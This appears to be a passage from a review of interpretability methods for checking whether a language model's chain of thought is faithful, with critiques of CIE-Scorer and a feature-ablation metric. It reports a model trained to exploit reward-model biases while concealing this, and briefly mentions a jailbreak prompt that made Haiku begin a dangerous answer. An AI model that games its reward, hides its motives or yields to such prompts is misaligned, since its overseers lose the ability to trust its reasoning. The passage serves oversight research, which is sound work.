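Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) addressed faithfulness directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their detector, CIE-Scorer, scores each chain of thought by the distance between an "internal" and an "external" version of its reasoning.

CIE-Scorer builds the internal version from attribution graphs. Tracing every token in a long chain takes too much memory, so it first drops tokens that the model was confident about. It then replaces each remaining token, lets the model finish the sentence, and measures how much the replacement changes the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions. It traces only the tokens with the largest effects and turns each sentence's graph into a vector. The external version is also one vector per sentence, an average of the model's internal states at layer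 15 while it processes that sentence.

CIE-Scorer links the sentences in each version by order and similarity, and looks for the best match between the two sets:

distance = smallest value of [α × difference in links + (1 − α) × difference in vectors],

where α sets the balance between the two differences. A chain counts as unfaithful if its distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is learned from human labels. During training, the loss for a chain labelled faithful is its distance s, and the loss for one labelled unfaithful is max(0, m − s), where m is a target distance. If m is 1 and an unfaithful chain has a distance of 0.3, the loss is 0.7, and training adjusts the vectors to move the two versions further apart. A large distance therefore means that the chain resembles those that people labelled unfaithful, but not necessarily that the text and the computation differed before training.

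The labels come from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark by some of the same researchers. Its annotators looked for chains that justify an answer already chosen or whose steps don't really connect the question to the answer. The table shows the share of chains that each method classified correctly on the benchmark's four sets of questions, all with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model judging the text |
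|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0% | out of memory | 52.9% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

A later table in the paper swaps the results for AQuA and HLE-Bio, but the text supports the order given here. Every accuracy for CIE-Scorer is a whole percentage, so the test sets may have had 100 chains each. If so, chance alone could explain the 3.3-point lead on AQuA. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, CIE-Scorer's leads over the best other method are smaller, at 1.4 to 4.2 points.

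Detectors trained on one set of questions sometimes worked well on another. On LogicQA, a detector trained on TruthfulQA achieved 90% of the F1 score of one trained on LogicQA itself. Transfer to or from AQuA was mostly below 50%.

A more basic limit is that the annotators could see only the text, question and answer, not the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility therefore applies here. The 78% accuracy measures agreement with human readers. If a chain fooled the readers and CIE-Scorer correctly flagged it, that would count as an error by CIE-Scorer.

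The detector also never compares the meaning of a sentence with the meaning of a feature. Both versions of the reasoning consist of the model's internal vectors, so a sentence could contain a false reason without producing an obvious mismatch. To show that the attribution graphs matter, Shen and colleagues would need to test a version of the detector that uses only the layer-15 vectors, or one that pairs each chain with graphs from a different chain. The variants they report instead change how the detector selects tokens, links sentences or encodes the graphs.

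### Removing concepts shared by two answers

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, from September 2026, needs no labels. It compares the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. The features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the test doesn't involve a replacement model. The researchers remove the features that both runs share from the direct run and measure the effect:

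Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

Suppose features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in the direct run, and features 3, 4 and 5 are active in the run with a chain of thought. If removing the shared features, 3 and 4, lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6. The paper treats a high Δp as evidence that the chain is faithful.

The researchers tested five open models on four sets of questions. Between 33% and 75% of the features in the direct run were shared, depending on the model and task. Averaged over layers, Δp ranged from 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy. Part of this range probably reflects differences in the models' confidence, since Δp can't exceed the answer's original probability. On LogiQA, Qwen3-8B scored 0.64 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.51, but this gap may overstate how much more faithful the larger model is. As a share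 of the effect of removing every active feature, their scores were 0.96 and 0.90.

The paper has better controls than most work in this area:

- Removing the same number of unshared features had almost no effect, even when the removed vectors were of matching size.
- Removing the features for the letters A to D from the test left 99.7% of the effect, so the result doesn't come from features that respond to the letters themselves.
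- Leaving out features shared on more than 90% of questions kept the whole effect for both Qwen models, but only 30% of it for Llama on LogiQA.
- Keeping only the shared features recovered the answer's full probability on average, compared with 45% for random features. For Llama, however, random features recovered at least 92%.

The control for letters could miss features for writing a letter, because the researchers found the letter features by giving the model a single letter to read. A feature for being about to write "B" may not be active when the model reads a letter, but it would be active in both runs just before the answer. Removing it would lower the answer's probability whatever the chain contained.

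A larger problem is that a chain could score very well even if the model ignores it. If the model answers from the question alone in both runs, the same features will probably be active in both, and removing them will stop the model from reaching the answer. A chain that gave the model a new way to reach the answer could share fewer features and score worse. The comparison also includes only questions on which the two answers agree, which excludes the cases where the chain changed the answer. Δp shows that the two runs depend on shared features, but it doesn't show that the chain describes those features or that the model used the chain.

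The researchers recognise part of this. For one LogiQA question about Chinese folk art, the automatic label of one shared feature mentions Chinese-to-English translation. The chain never mentions translation, though the questions come from a translated Chinese civil service exam. The researchers conclude that a chain may leave out concepts that matter to the answer. But they removed all the shared features in a layer together, so their test doesn't show that this particular feature affected the answer.

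A large overlap in features also poorly predicted the shared features' effect. When the overlap was above its median, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers found a correlation of 0.30 between Δp and CIE-Scorer's distance for Llama on LogiQA. They treat this as a sign that the two measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. But a high Δp is meant to indicate a faithful chain, while a high distance is meant to indicate an unfaithful one. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention in the comparison, the positive correlation means the two measures tend to disagree.

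### Possible causes of a mismatch

If a graph and a chain of thought conflict, either may be wrong. Each possible cause of the conflict needs its own control.

The most direct way to test a chain of thought is to change the cause it names, or one it leaves out, and observe the original model. In Haiku's cosine example, the test was to change the answer the user suggested. If Haiku's answer had stayed the same, the path the graph shows from the user's 4 would have been in doubt.

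Error nodes matter most when the graph lacks something that the text describes. Suppose a chain of thought describes carrying a 1, but the graph has no feature for carrying. If error nodes supply 5% of the influence on that digit, the missing feature is fairly good evidence that the model didn't compute the digit as described. If they supply 50%, the carrying could be in the half that the graph doesn't explain. This percentage should be measured for the disputed token, not averaged across tokens. Error nodes are less of a problem when the graph does contain the described path, especially if an intervention in the original model confirms it.

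Researchers can check for an effect of frozen attention by running the same intervention twice, once with the recorded attention patterns and once letting the model compute new ones. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a prompt that tricks Haiku into starting to answer a dangerous request, which it then refuses at the start of its second sentence. In the graph, the refusal is partly due to features for beginning a new sentence. Switching these features off mostly changed the wording of the refusal when attention was frozen, but made Haiku continue to comply when it was not. The features' main role was to change where the model attended, which the graph did not show.

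If a feature is labelled wrongly, an accurate graph can seem to disagree with an honest chain of thought. Ameisen and colleagues could catch their mislabelled addition features by checking every problem in the range. For features about subjects less orderly than arithmetic, researchers can write new texts that fit one possible label but not another, and see which texts activate the feature.

Researchers can test the whole procedure by planting a cause in a model, because they then know the right answer in advance. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored it during training, and to keep quiet about it. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they removed the dialogue format. Suppressing this and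 related features lowered the probability of starting such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The method found a motive that the model didn't disclose, though the researchers knew what to look for.

### Possible causes of a match

A match between the features and the chain of thought can also be an artefact, because the person who labels and groups the features has often read the chain of thought and may choose labels that fit it. For example, a feature active on both "square root" and "divide" could get either label, depending on which one appears in the chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't fit the labels to those results, but they could still have fitted them to the chain of thought.

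Labelling with the text in view can make a match much weaker evidence that a chain is faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 chains are unfaithful, and that a careful comparison finds a mismatch in 24 of these and in 14 of the 70 faithful chains. Of the 62 matches, 6 (about 10%) are unfaithful. If labelling with the text in view turns half of all the mismatches into matches, there are 81 matches, of which 18 (22%) are unfaithful. A mismatch is as informative as before, because 63% of mismatches come from unfaithful chains in both cases.

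One person can label the features without seeing the chain of thought, so that it doesn't influence the labels. A second person can then compare the labelled graph with several chains that reach the same answer by different methods, only one of which the model wrote. If the graph fits the other chains equally well, its match with the model's own chain is only weak evidence that the chain reflects the model's computation.

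The text itself can also create a match by activating features. Once a model has written "multiply", features for multiplication may be active because the word is in the input, whether or not the model multiplied anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by building the graph before the model writes the disputed step. They can also insert the same sentence into a chain where it is false. If the same features become active there too, they are not evidence that the model did what the sentence describes.
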